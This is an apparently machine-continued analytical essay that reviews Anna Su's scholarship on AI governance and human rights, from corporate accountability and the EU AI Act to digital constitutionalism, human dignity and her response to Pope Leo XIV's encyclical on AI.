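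Su promises a way to hold companies "legally accountable," but the Guiding Principles are not legally binding, as she acknowledges. She replies that many companies have adopted procedures based on them and that negotiators are working on a binding treaty. This shows that the principles have influence, but not that they make companies legally accountable. She is more persuasive when she restates her claim as a national legal system informed by human rights law being better than one that relies on corporate ethics. The national legislature would then make companies accountable, and human rights law would guide the laws it passes.

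Su sees some value in ethics codes. Cisco, a networking equipment maker, has published a statement on how AI may affect particular articles of the Universal Declaration and what the company is doing about it. Su calls the statement unusual and thinks it shows that company statements and human rights law can strengthen each other.

### Weak enforcement

International bodies can shame a government or a company but can rarely compel it to act. Su writes that beyond shaming, "international enforcement is nonexistent," though she thinks the European system may do better. National courts are the usual alternative to international bodies, but only where they work well. Su finds no clear legal remedy for victims of the surveillance in Xinjiang.

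Her first example of a successful lawsuit is *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Arkansas had begun to use an algorithm to decide how many hours of care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. It cut the hours of some severely disabled people so far that they went without food, medicine or a toilet for long periods. A county judge issued a temporary order against the new rule, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. These were state courts, not a federal court as Su writes, and the recipients lived at home, not in a "disabled home". The judges relied on the agency's failure to give the public proper notice of the rule, as state administrative law requires. The case shows that a court can stop a harmful algorithm, but it did not involve human rights law.

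*Bridges*, the British case on police facial recognition, is a better example. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Su mistakenly calls this provision "Section 8 of the European Court of Human Rights." The judges objected that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where to place the cameras. British courts can apply the convention because Parliament has written its main rights into national law. This fits Su's view that human rights law works best through a national system.

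She answers the objection by quoting the human rights lawyer Philip Alston on the need for international and local movements to work together, and adds that human rights law provides both a vocabulary and institutions. "Whether this suffices remains to be seen," she writes. Four years later, in *Human Rights and AI Governance*, remarks to a UN meeting in Geneva, Lampell (2026) was still complaining about the lack of a remedy. He said that people harmed by AI-driven decisions too often had no meaningful way to challenge them, and that AI agents would probably make this worse.

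### Individual claims and structural causes

A human rights case usually concerns what happened to one person. Critics such as Samuel Moyn argue that human rights law has therefore done little about economic inequality. Su applies this point to automated welfare. A claimant may win back a benefit that an algorithm wrongly refused, without anyone asking why the government automated the system or whom the change was meant to serve. She also cites studies finding that lawsuits over social rights in poorer countries have tended to help the middle and upper classes more than the poor.

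Su thinks *Bridges* has the same weakness, because although a right to privacy can protect a person from the police, it cannot address the data economy that makes facial recognition so widely available. She is right about the data economy, but the judges looked beyond one man's privacy and also held that the police had breached their statutory duty to promote equality by not checking whether the software was biased by race or sex.

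Su counters that courts and regulators can read rights more broadly, and cites the Canadian ruling on Clearview AI as an example. The American company had collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them by face. It argued that Canadian law did not apply to it and that it needed no consent to use public images. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities rejected both arguments in February 2021 and found that the company had engaged in mass surveillance. Su dates the ruling to December 2021, when the provincial authorities followed it with binding orders.

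The regulators treated the collection as a harm to the whole population, but they applied Canadian privacy statutes, so the ruling is weak evidence of what international human rights law can do. Su has better evidence from the European Court of Human Rights, which has required states to change their institutions in cases about the right to life and the prohibition of torture.

### Cooptation and the Myanmar assessment

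Cooptation occurs when powerful actors use human rights language or procedures to legitimize what they already do. Su is most concerned about the human rights impact assessment, a study of how a product or project may harm people's rights. The company responsible for the product or project often commissions the study. Su accepts that these studies can reveal risks before anyone uses a system, but a company may come to treat a completed study as proof of compliance and later use it to resist claims from people the system has harmed. Political arguments about what a right requires then become technical arguments about measurement, and the company regulates itself. At that point, she thinks, human rights law may be no stronger than an ethics code.

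One of her two examples comes from mining. Nevsun Resources, a Canadian company, operated the Bisha mine in Eritrea (the article's text says Ethiopia, but its footnote correctly says Eritrea). In 2015 an outside auditor concluded that the risk of child labor there was "remote." Eritrean workers sued the company in Canada over forced labor and torture, and Su writes that the Supreme Court of Canada rejected Nevsun's argument that they should sue in Eritrea. The courts of British Columbia had already rejected that argument. In 2020 the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that the workers could go to trial on claims based on customary international law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. Nevsun settled later that year.

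The example does not support her point very well, because the auditor's remark concerned child labor and the lawsuit concerned other abuses. It better supports her claim about accountability, because a majority of the judges accepted that a company might be directly liable for breaking international human rights norms, which goes further than the Guiding Principles.

Her other example is Facebook in Myanmar. Su writes that a UN investigation found the company had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred of the Rohingya. She adds that Facebook then commissioned an assessment, which "predictably" found that the company had not caused or contributed to any harm. The head of the UN fact-finding mission used the phrase "determining role" in March 2018 to describe social media in general. In its report that September, the mission called Facebook "a useful instrument" for those spreading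 hate and asked for an independent examination of how far its posts had led to violence.

The assessment, by the consultancy BSR, was more critical than Su's summary suggests. BSR wrote that people were using Facebook to incite violence offline, and recommended changes to how the company enforced its rules. When Facebook published the assessment in November 2018, it agreed that it had not been doing enough. Su relies on the researchers Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal, who found that BSR had not adequately examined the most serious effects of Facebook's product. They still consider such assessments valuable if they cover both technical and social factors.

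Even so, the case supports her concern about cooptation. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that causes or contributes to harm should help remedy it, but one whose services are merely linked to the harm need not. Facebook could therefore admit shortcomings without accepting that it owed the Rohingya anything, and it later turned down refugees who asked it to pay for a $1 million education project. Amnesty International concluded in September 2022 that the company had substantially contributed to the harm and owed the Rohingya a remedy.

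Su adds that a debate about assessments leaves out the prior question of whether some systems should exist. She criticizes a UNESCO draft on AI ethics for skipping that question.

### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Parts of the article soon became outdated. Su placed general AI "very much in the far future" and described existing systems as narrow tools for discrete functions. OpenAI released ChatGPT sixteen days after the article appeared, and a single model can now write software, give legal advice and act as a therapist. Most of Su's argument concerns institutions and still applies, but impact assessments become harder, because an assessor can identify the people whom a bail algorithm affects but cannot foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose model.

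She also wrote before either of the main laws on AI and human rights existed. The EU AI Act, then a proposal, has been in force since August 2024. Regulators can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. Rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Rather than ethics codes, Su preferred binding legislation that draws on human rights, and the Act is the regional version of such legislation.

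The Act also answers some of her objections, because it lets legislators decide that some systems should not exist, without waiting for an individual to sue. It bans certain uses, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, which was Clearview's method. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes further bans, set for December 2, 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

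The EU AI Act's effect on regulatory arbitrage is mixed. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) notes that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so a company that wants European customers cannot escape it by moving abroad. But Amnesty has objected that the Act does not stop European companies from exporting systems that are illegal in the EU.

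The rules closest to Su's examples have not yet taken effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. Under those obligations, public bodies and some private companies must assess how such a system affects fundamental rights before they use it. They write the assessment themselves and send the results to a regulator, so the procedure is open to the abuse that Su describes.

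The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on the subject and is open to countries outside Europe, which makes it the closest thing yet to the shared framework Su proposed. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from the organization's member states. By October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, from the EU, which is not a member state.

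Even if it enters into force, the convention would let each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, the EU will rely on the AI Act, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures." The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed the treaty, but China and the African states have not. For now, the treaty therefore does little about either the competition between the two leading AI powers or the exclusion of poorer countries.

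## New rights and human dignity in her writing on AI since 2022

In her 2022 article, Su mainly asked what existing human rights law could do about AI. Her other work since that year focuses more on gaps in that law. She has called for rights specific to digital life and has turned to human dignity, the equal worth of every person, which human rights documents name as the basis for rights.

### A charter for digital life

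Digital constitutionalism is the effort to limit public and private power online through rights and other constitutional principles. Su gave a keynote lecture on it, titled "A Constitution for the Metaverse?", at a Schwartz Reisman Institute conference on June 22, 2022. "Metaverse" was a name for the shared virtual worlds that Facebook's owner, Meta, was then promoting.

Private companies run most of the platforms on which people search, shop and argue, and their terms and conditions work much like public rules. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Anna Su explores digital constitutionalism and the futures of digital governance*, Su argued that a charter of digital rights would be most effective as an international framework. In her view, it should adapt existing rights and add new ones for digital settings, because a specific vocabulary can make people's claims more legitimate.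 She wanted the charter to serve as a code of conduct and instill shared values such as equality and the rule of law, as well as give judges something to enforce.

Su warned of path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. The internet began with ideals of open access and transparent protocols, but companies later built closed "walled gardens." She thought people needed to know this history to understand what had gone wrong. She also hoped the project would expose the shortcomings of liberal constitutionalism and help people "get rights right."

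The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists several existing efforts, which differ greatly in legal force. Spain's Charter of Digital Rights of July 2021 creates no enforceable rights. Canada's Bill C-27, which would have rewritten the country's privacy rules and regulated AI, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the strongest, because regulators can fine companies that break it. Su acknowledged that enforcement was limited, especially across borders, but considered a charter a worthwhile start because it would carry some global legitimacy.

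Critics of digital constitutionalism object to both its theory and its name. Golia (2023), in *Critique of digital constitutionalism*, finds that scholars often build uncritically on liberal theories centered on the state. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Su, who had already called for a move beyond the state. Yilma, in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, reports the objection that scholars are using an old and demanding word for mere regulation and self-regulation. This second objection does apply to the talk, at least as the institute describes it. The institute counts Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, among the practices that could contribute to digital constitutionalism. But Facebook wrote the board's charter and can decline its policy recommendations, whereas a constitution is supposed to bind the powerful whether or not they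 agree.

In *Against digital constitutionalism*, Terzis (2024) rejects the idea altogether. Users can only accept a platform's terms or leave, whereas citizens can try to change their constitution. The public may debate how a social network moderates posts, but not whether advertising should pay for social networks. Terzis also denies that technology companies grew powerful because the law was absent, citing the European Commission's decision to let Google buy the advertising company DoubleClick and the GDPR's acceptance of direct marketing as a legitimate reason to process personal data. A digital constitution that took the companies' power for granted could make that power look legitimate and protect it from challenge.

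That danger resembles the cooptation Su described in her 2022 article, and her talk does not resolve it. Su and Terzis both draw on history, but she begins with the origins of the internet and he begins with nineteenth-century corporate and international law. Terzis is less convincing on what to do instead. He wants the public to have a say in how companies design their products, but admits that the companies will not allow it.

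In her CV, Su (2023) lists "Digital Constitutionalism," an article with Giovanni De Gregorio, as forthcoming in an annual review of law and social science in 2024. De Gregorio is a leading advocate of digital constitutionalism and one of the main scholars Terzis criticizes. The article does not seem to have appeared, and the University of Toronto does not include it among Su's selected publications. She was also working on a paper called "Digital Constitutionalism and the Fate of Rights."

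### The Renieris review and who should own technology companies

Elizabeth Renieris argues in *Beyond Data* (2023) that lawmakers have spent fifty years protecting data and largely forgotten to protect people. Privacy laws rely on notice and consent, which fail when people do not know who is collecting data or drawing inferences about them. Technology companies have adopted a narrow idea of privacy as confidentiality, which lets them claim to protect users' data while keeping it inside their own systems and gaining power. Renieris proposes returning to the human rights ideas from which data protection began.

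In her July 2023 review, *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, Su largely accepts this diagnosis. She particularly values the book's history of privacy law because it shows that technology companies and their products are not inevitable. But she calls the book "light on details" about how human rights would work in practice, a complaint she had made in 2022 about other advocates. She suggests working through the areas where automated decisions matter most, as Philip Alston did for welfare systems when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty.

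Su does not think it new or controversial to apply human rights law to AI. "There is no AI exceptionalism for human rights," she writes, just as there is none in tort, contract or antitrust law. The two 1966 covenants therefore apply to AI as well. The comparison with tort law is uneven, however, because someone injured by an AI product can sue the manufacturer in tort but not under the covenants, which bind only states.

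Su is interested in new rights but does not commit to any particular list. She mentions Wendy Wong's right to data literacy, Nita Farahany's right to cognitive liberty, and the work of Yuval Shany and Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky on digital human rights. She also thinks freedom of thought and conscience, which lawyers have neglected in favor of speech and religion, "could use some reinvigoration." Reviving an old right has a practical advantage over creating one, because freedom of thought is already in a covenant that more than 170 states have ratified and that permits no restrictions on that freedom.

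Su finds it unclear how human rights could serve as the main framework for governing technology, because privacy became a popular cause in the same years that companies built their businesses on surveillance. She wants future scholars to ask who should own and control the companies, and whether a reading of human rights less focused on individual autonomy could address structural inequality.

The question of ownership goes well beyond her 2022 article, which dealt with how companies behave. Human rights law offers little help with it. In 1990 the committee that monitors the economic covenant said the treaty is neutral between economic systems, so an answer would have to come from company law, competition law or politics. Terzis also wants ownership open to debate, and quotes De Gregorio's statement that digital constitutionalism "would not mean intervening in the market." On this point Su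 seems closer to Terzis, the critic, than to De Gregorio, her intended coauthor.

In *A Historiography of Amnesia* (2024), André Dao reviews the same book much more harshly. He argues that scholars of technology who turn to human rights have forgotten a large critical literature, and that Renieris wants to return to a past that never existed, in which human rights stood above politics. Most of this criticism does not apply to Su, who opens her review with the critical literature and ends by asking for a full reckoning with the limits of human rights.

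Su accepts Renieris's history too quickly. She quotes a 1975 definition by the legal scholar Frits Hondius as evidence that data protection was once about people. But his definition also covers the security of the stored information, and protecting people's fundamental rights and freedoms is a stated purpose of the GDPR in its first article. The stated purpose of data protection has changed less than Su and Renieris suggest, and the failure may lie more in how governments have applied the law.

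### Women's rights as a precedent

Human rights law has expanded before to cover harms it had neglected. Su (2025), in *Gender equality, AI, and the future of human rights*, discusses the work of Rebecca Cook, a Toronto law professor who helped bring women's experience into international law. Su applies Cook's work to biased algorithms and to violence against women that technology makes easier. She notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, and the Council of Europe's AI convention both include principles of gender equality. She again sees the dominance of private companies as a difficulty. She concludes that lawyers can reimagine human rights doctrines and institutions to address such problems, as Cook did.

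The precedent is good because women's rights lawyers also had to deal with private conduct. The 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women requires states to act against discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise." A government that has ratified it must therefore address a private employer's biased hiring software, and no new right is needed. But the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has never ratified the convention, and many other states have attached reservations.

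### A right to reality

Su takes a more ambitious position on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. In *A Right to Reality*, Su (2025) holds that no existing vocabulary can fully express its risks. She uses human dignity to identify the human interests at stake, and calls doing so "itself a worldmaking activity." She aims to articulate the concerns that matter for building a world in which humans and machines can coexist.

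The article's date is uncertain. The Social Science Research Council lists it under 2025 in the *Nordic Journal of Human Rights*, but in May 2026 the University of Toronto still listed it as forthcoming that year. Journals often publish articles online before assigning them to an issue, which may explain the difference. Su was already working on it in August 2023, when the title was "A Right to Reality?" with a question mark.

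She therefore did not take the phrase from Frazier (2023), in *The Right to Reality*, an essay that Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, published that December. Frazier means a right to unaltered or "organic" content. Social media platforms would sort what they carry into four classes:

- Class 1 is work that people wrote from research done by people.
- Class 2 is work that people wrote with the help of AI research.
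- Class 3 has a moderate risk that AI created or altered it.
- Class 4 has a high risk that AI created or altered it.

Users could then choose which classes to see. Frazier looks to American state constitutions for a legal basis, because courts in Pennsylvania, California and New Jersey have sometimes protected speech on private property. He expects a new test that would treat a platform as a state actor if government used it to encourage public participation. He thinks the right could survive a free speech challenge because platforms would have to label content but not remove it.

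This proposal is clear about who owes what to whom, but it depends on platforms being able to tell how a text was made, a problem Frazier leaves to others. Even perfect labels would not help people who grow attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, though an argument from dignity might cover their situation.

Odanga Madung, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, also starts from dignity in proposing a "right not to be generated." Madung was responding to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company, which people had used to produce undressed images of others. Existing terms seem adequate in this case, since privacy and consent describe the wrong well, and the EU would not need to recognize a new right to ban systems that make such images. Su's claim that existing terms fall short is more plausible for harms that people accept willingly or do not notice.

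### Whether dignity is too vague

Dignity may be too vague to supply the missing vocabulary. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, point out that the EU AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. They distinguish status dignity, which depends on a person's rank, manners or merit, from intrinsic dignity, which every human being has. If intrinsic dignity is inviolable, AI cannot, strictly speaking, damage it. Critics who say that a technology damages dignity probably mean that it treats people as if they had none, but they seldom explain how.

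Rueda and colleagues also find that people appeal to dignity to argue both for and against the same inventions, such as robots that care for the elderly. Often the word stands in for something more definite, such as autonomy or non-discrimination, and they would rather discuss those values directly. Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024), in *Digital Dignity*, share part of this worry. They consider dignity essential to the law but also call it a "shibboleth," an idea with great moral force and no clear content.

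Su uses dignity to identify the interests at stake. A problem with this method is that once she has named those interests, a lawyer could protect them without mentioning dignity. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) defend the concept in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation but is not the same as any of them. A system can give people more autonomy while treating them unequally, so a designer who measures only autonomy will miss the inequality. They ask writers to specify which kind of dignity they mean and whether they are judging the designer's intentions or the user's experience.

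In *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defends dignity on political grounds. He argues that it entered human rights law to help prevent atrocities and that nobody should discard it without a tested replacement. This is a good reason to keep the word in treaties, but it does not show that courts can use dignity to decide cases about chatbots.

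*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) makes a precise argument from dignity. It starts from the idea that respect is a relation between beings who can hold each other to moral demands. Chatbots imitate such beings but lack the moral and rational capacities that respect requires, so people who treat one as a moral partner may fail to respect themselves. But a right is a claim against someone else, and here the wrong lies partly in the user's own conduct. A right would have to be directed at the company, for designing the chatbot to invite this treatment.

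Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, doubts that even a precise account would suffice. She argues that AI gradually weakens the assumptions behind human rights. People can no longer understand the systems that harm them or hold anyone accountable, and the reasons for rights such as privacy and freedom of thought begin to fail. In her view, even broad interpretations of dignity cannot deal with these new challenges. Su is more hopeful about dignity, but she expressed a similar worry about gradual change in 2026 when writing about a Catholic account of it.

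### The essay on *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. This formal letter on Church teaching concerns the human person in the age of AI. Su (2026) responded that July in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, an essay that the Social Science Research Council published jointly with The Immanent Frame.

The pope bases dignity on the belief that God made humans in his image. He describes people as beings with bodies, relationships, feelings and a conscience, who cannot have these traits without vulnerability, failure and death. He warns against reducing people to output or data and making efficiency the highest value. Some technologists hope to engineer frailty away, but Su writes that "you cannot optimize your way to love" and finds it radical that the pope locates the beauty of humanity in its frailty.

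She observes that anyone who follows AI ethics will recognize much of the encyclical's advice, including that technology is never neutral because designers build their priorities into it, that the public should take part in decisions, and that someone should be responsible at every stage of an AI system's life. The Catholic setting is less familiar. The pope draws on *Gaudium et Spes*, which the Second Vatican Council issued in 1965 on the same day as the declaration on religious freedom that Su had studied in "Catholic Constitutionalism." *Gaudium et Spes* committed the Church to engaging with the modern world after a long period of defensiveness. The pope accordingly judges AI by principles such as solidarity and the common good, and asks people to "disarm AI," by which he means giving up the pursuit of commercial or geopolitical domination.

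Su praises the encyclical mainly for bringing a moral dimension to the discussion of technology and for giving legitimacy to critics of biased models, exploitative data practices and concentrated economic power. She thinks the message has particular force because the Church answers to neither shareholders nor governments.

She also welcomes its timing. Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on labor, in 1891, and its support for unions and living wages later influenced policy. Su places it near the end of the first Industrial Revolution, although historians usually end that period around 1840. The earlier end date strengthens her contrast, since Leo XIV has addressed AI much earlier in its development than Leo XIII addressed industrialization.

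Her main criticism is that the encyclical says too little about what being human means. The political analyst Yuval Levin had complained that the pope defines AI too narrowly, by what it lacks, and so cannot account for how much it may change the world. Su agrees that AI is stranger than earlier tools, because it could replace human agency. But she argues that even if people do not yet know everything AI can do, "we should have a good idea of what humanity is." She asks whether humans are distinctive because they alone can have a loving relationship with a Creator, and what love and autonomy now mean. She expects the Church to be able to answer such questions, but does not answer them herself.

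Chris Olah, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the presentation of the encyclical at the Vatican and, as Su reports, said that researchers were finding functional equivalents of human emotions in advanced models. If human dignity depends on capacities such as affection, a machine with similar capacities might have some claim to it. Rueda and colleagues cite philosophers who already argue that AI could meet Kant's standard for dignity, which is based on reason and moral autonomy. If human dignity comes from being made in the image of God, nothing a machine can do will affect it, but that argument persuades mainly people who share the belief.

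Su also objects to the pope's choice of biblical stories. He contrasts the Tower of Babel, which people built out of pride, with the rebuilding of Jerusalem under Nehemiah, which they did as a community. In both stories human nature stays the same, and people choose how to use what they can build. Su replies that AI could change how people see technology and, in the process, change the people making that choice.

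To explain how, she turns to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that people form virtues through repeated action and lose them through disuse. Her examples are prudence, patience, courage and the ability to love. When AI makes decisions for people, changes how they grieve or shapes their emotional lives, they have fewer occasions to practice these virtues, and so fewer occasions "through which we become fully human."

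Aquinas supports most of this. In the *Summa Theologiae* he explains that a habit weakens when people stop acting on it, because nothing then restrains their contrary impulses. But he makes an exception for charity, the love of God and neighbor, which does not fade merely from disuse because God gives it directly. He does accept that friendships end through neglect, and Su's point about love works better if she means friendship and other ordinary attachments.

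Su offers no evidence that AI reduces the occasions for virtue overall, and the effect must vary with how people use it. A nurse whose software writes up the records may have more time to be patient with the people in their care, while someone who asks a chatbot to write every difficult letter loses chances to practice courage. Her argument is strongest for grief and close relationships, where much of the value lies in the effort and little is gained by saving it.

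This argument is also hard to turn into a right, because nobody violates the rights of people who freely let a machine decide for them. A right to make one's own decisions could stop an employer or a government from imposing AI, but it could not make anyone practice prudence. Getting people to do so would depend more on schools, professional training and product design than on courts.

Su proposes adding a story from the prophet Isaiah about a man who burns part of a log as firewood, carves an idol from the rest and does not see the absurdity. She reads it as a lesson about recognizing truth as well as about idolatry. The encyclical gives people tools for judging AI, but Su calls it "a prior question" whether they will keep the faculties to use them. She suggests the Church's most important contribution may be to keep reminding people to recognize their own humanity. To do that, it would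 need the fuller account of humanity that she finds missing from the encyclical.
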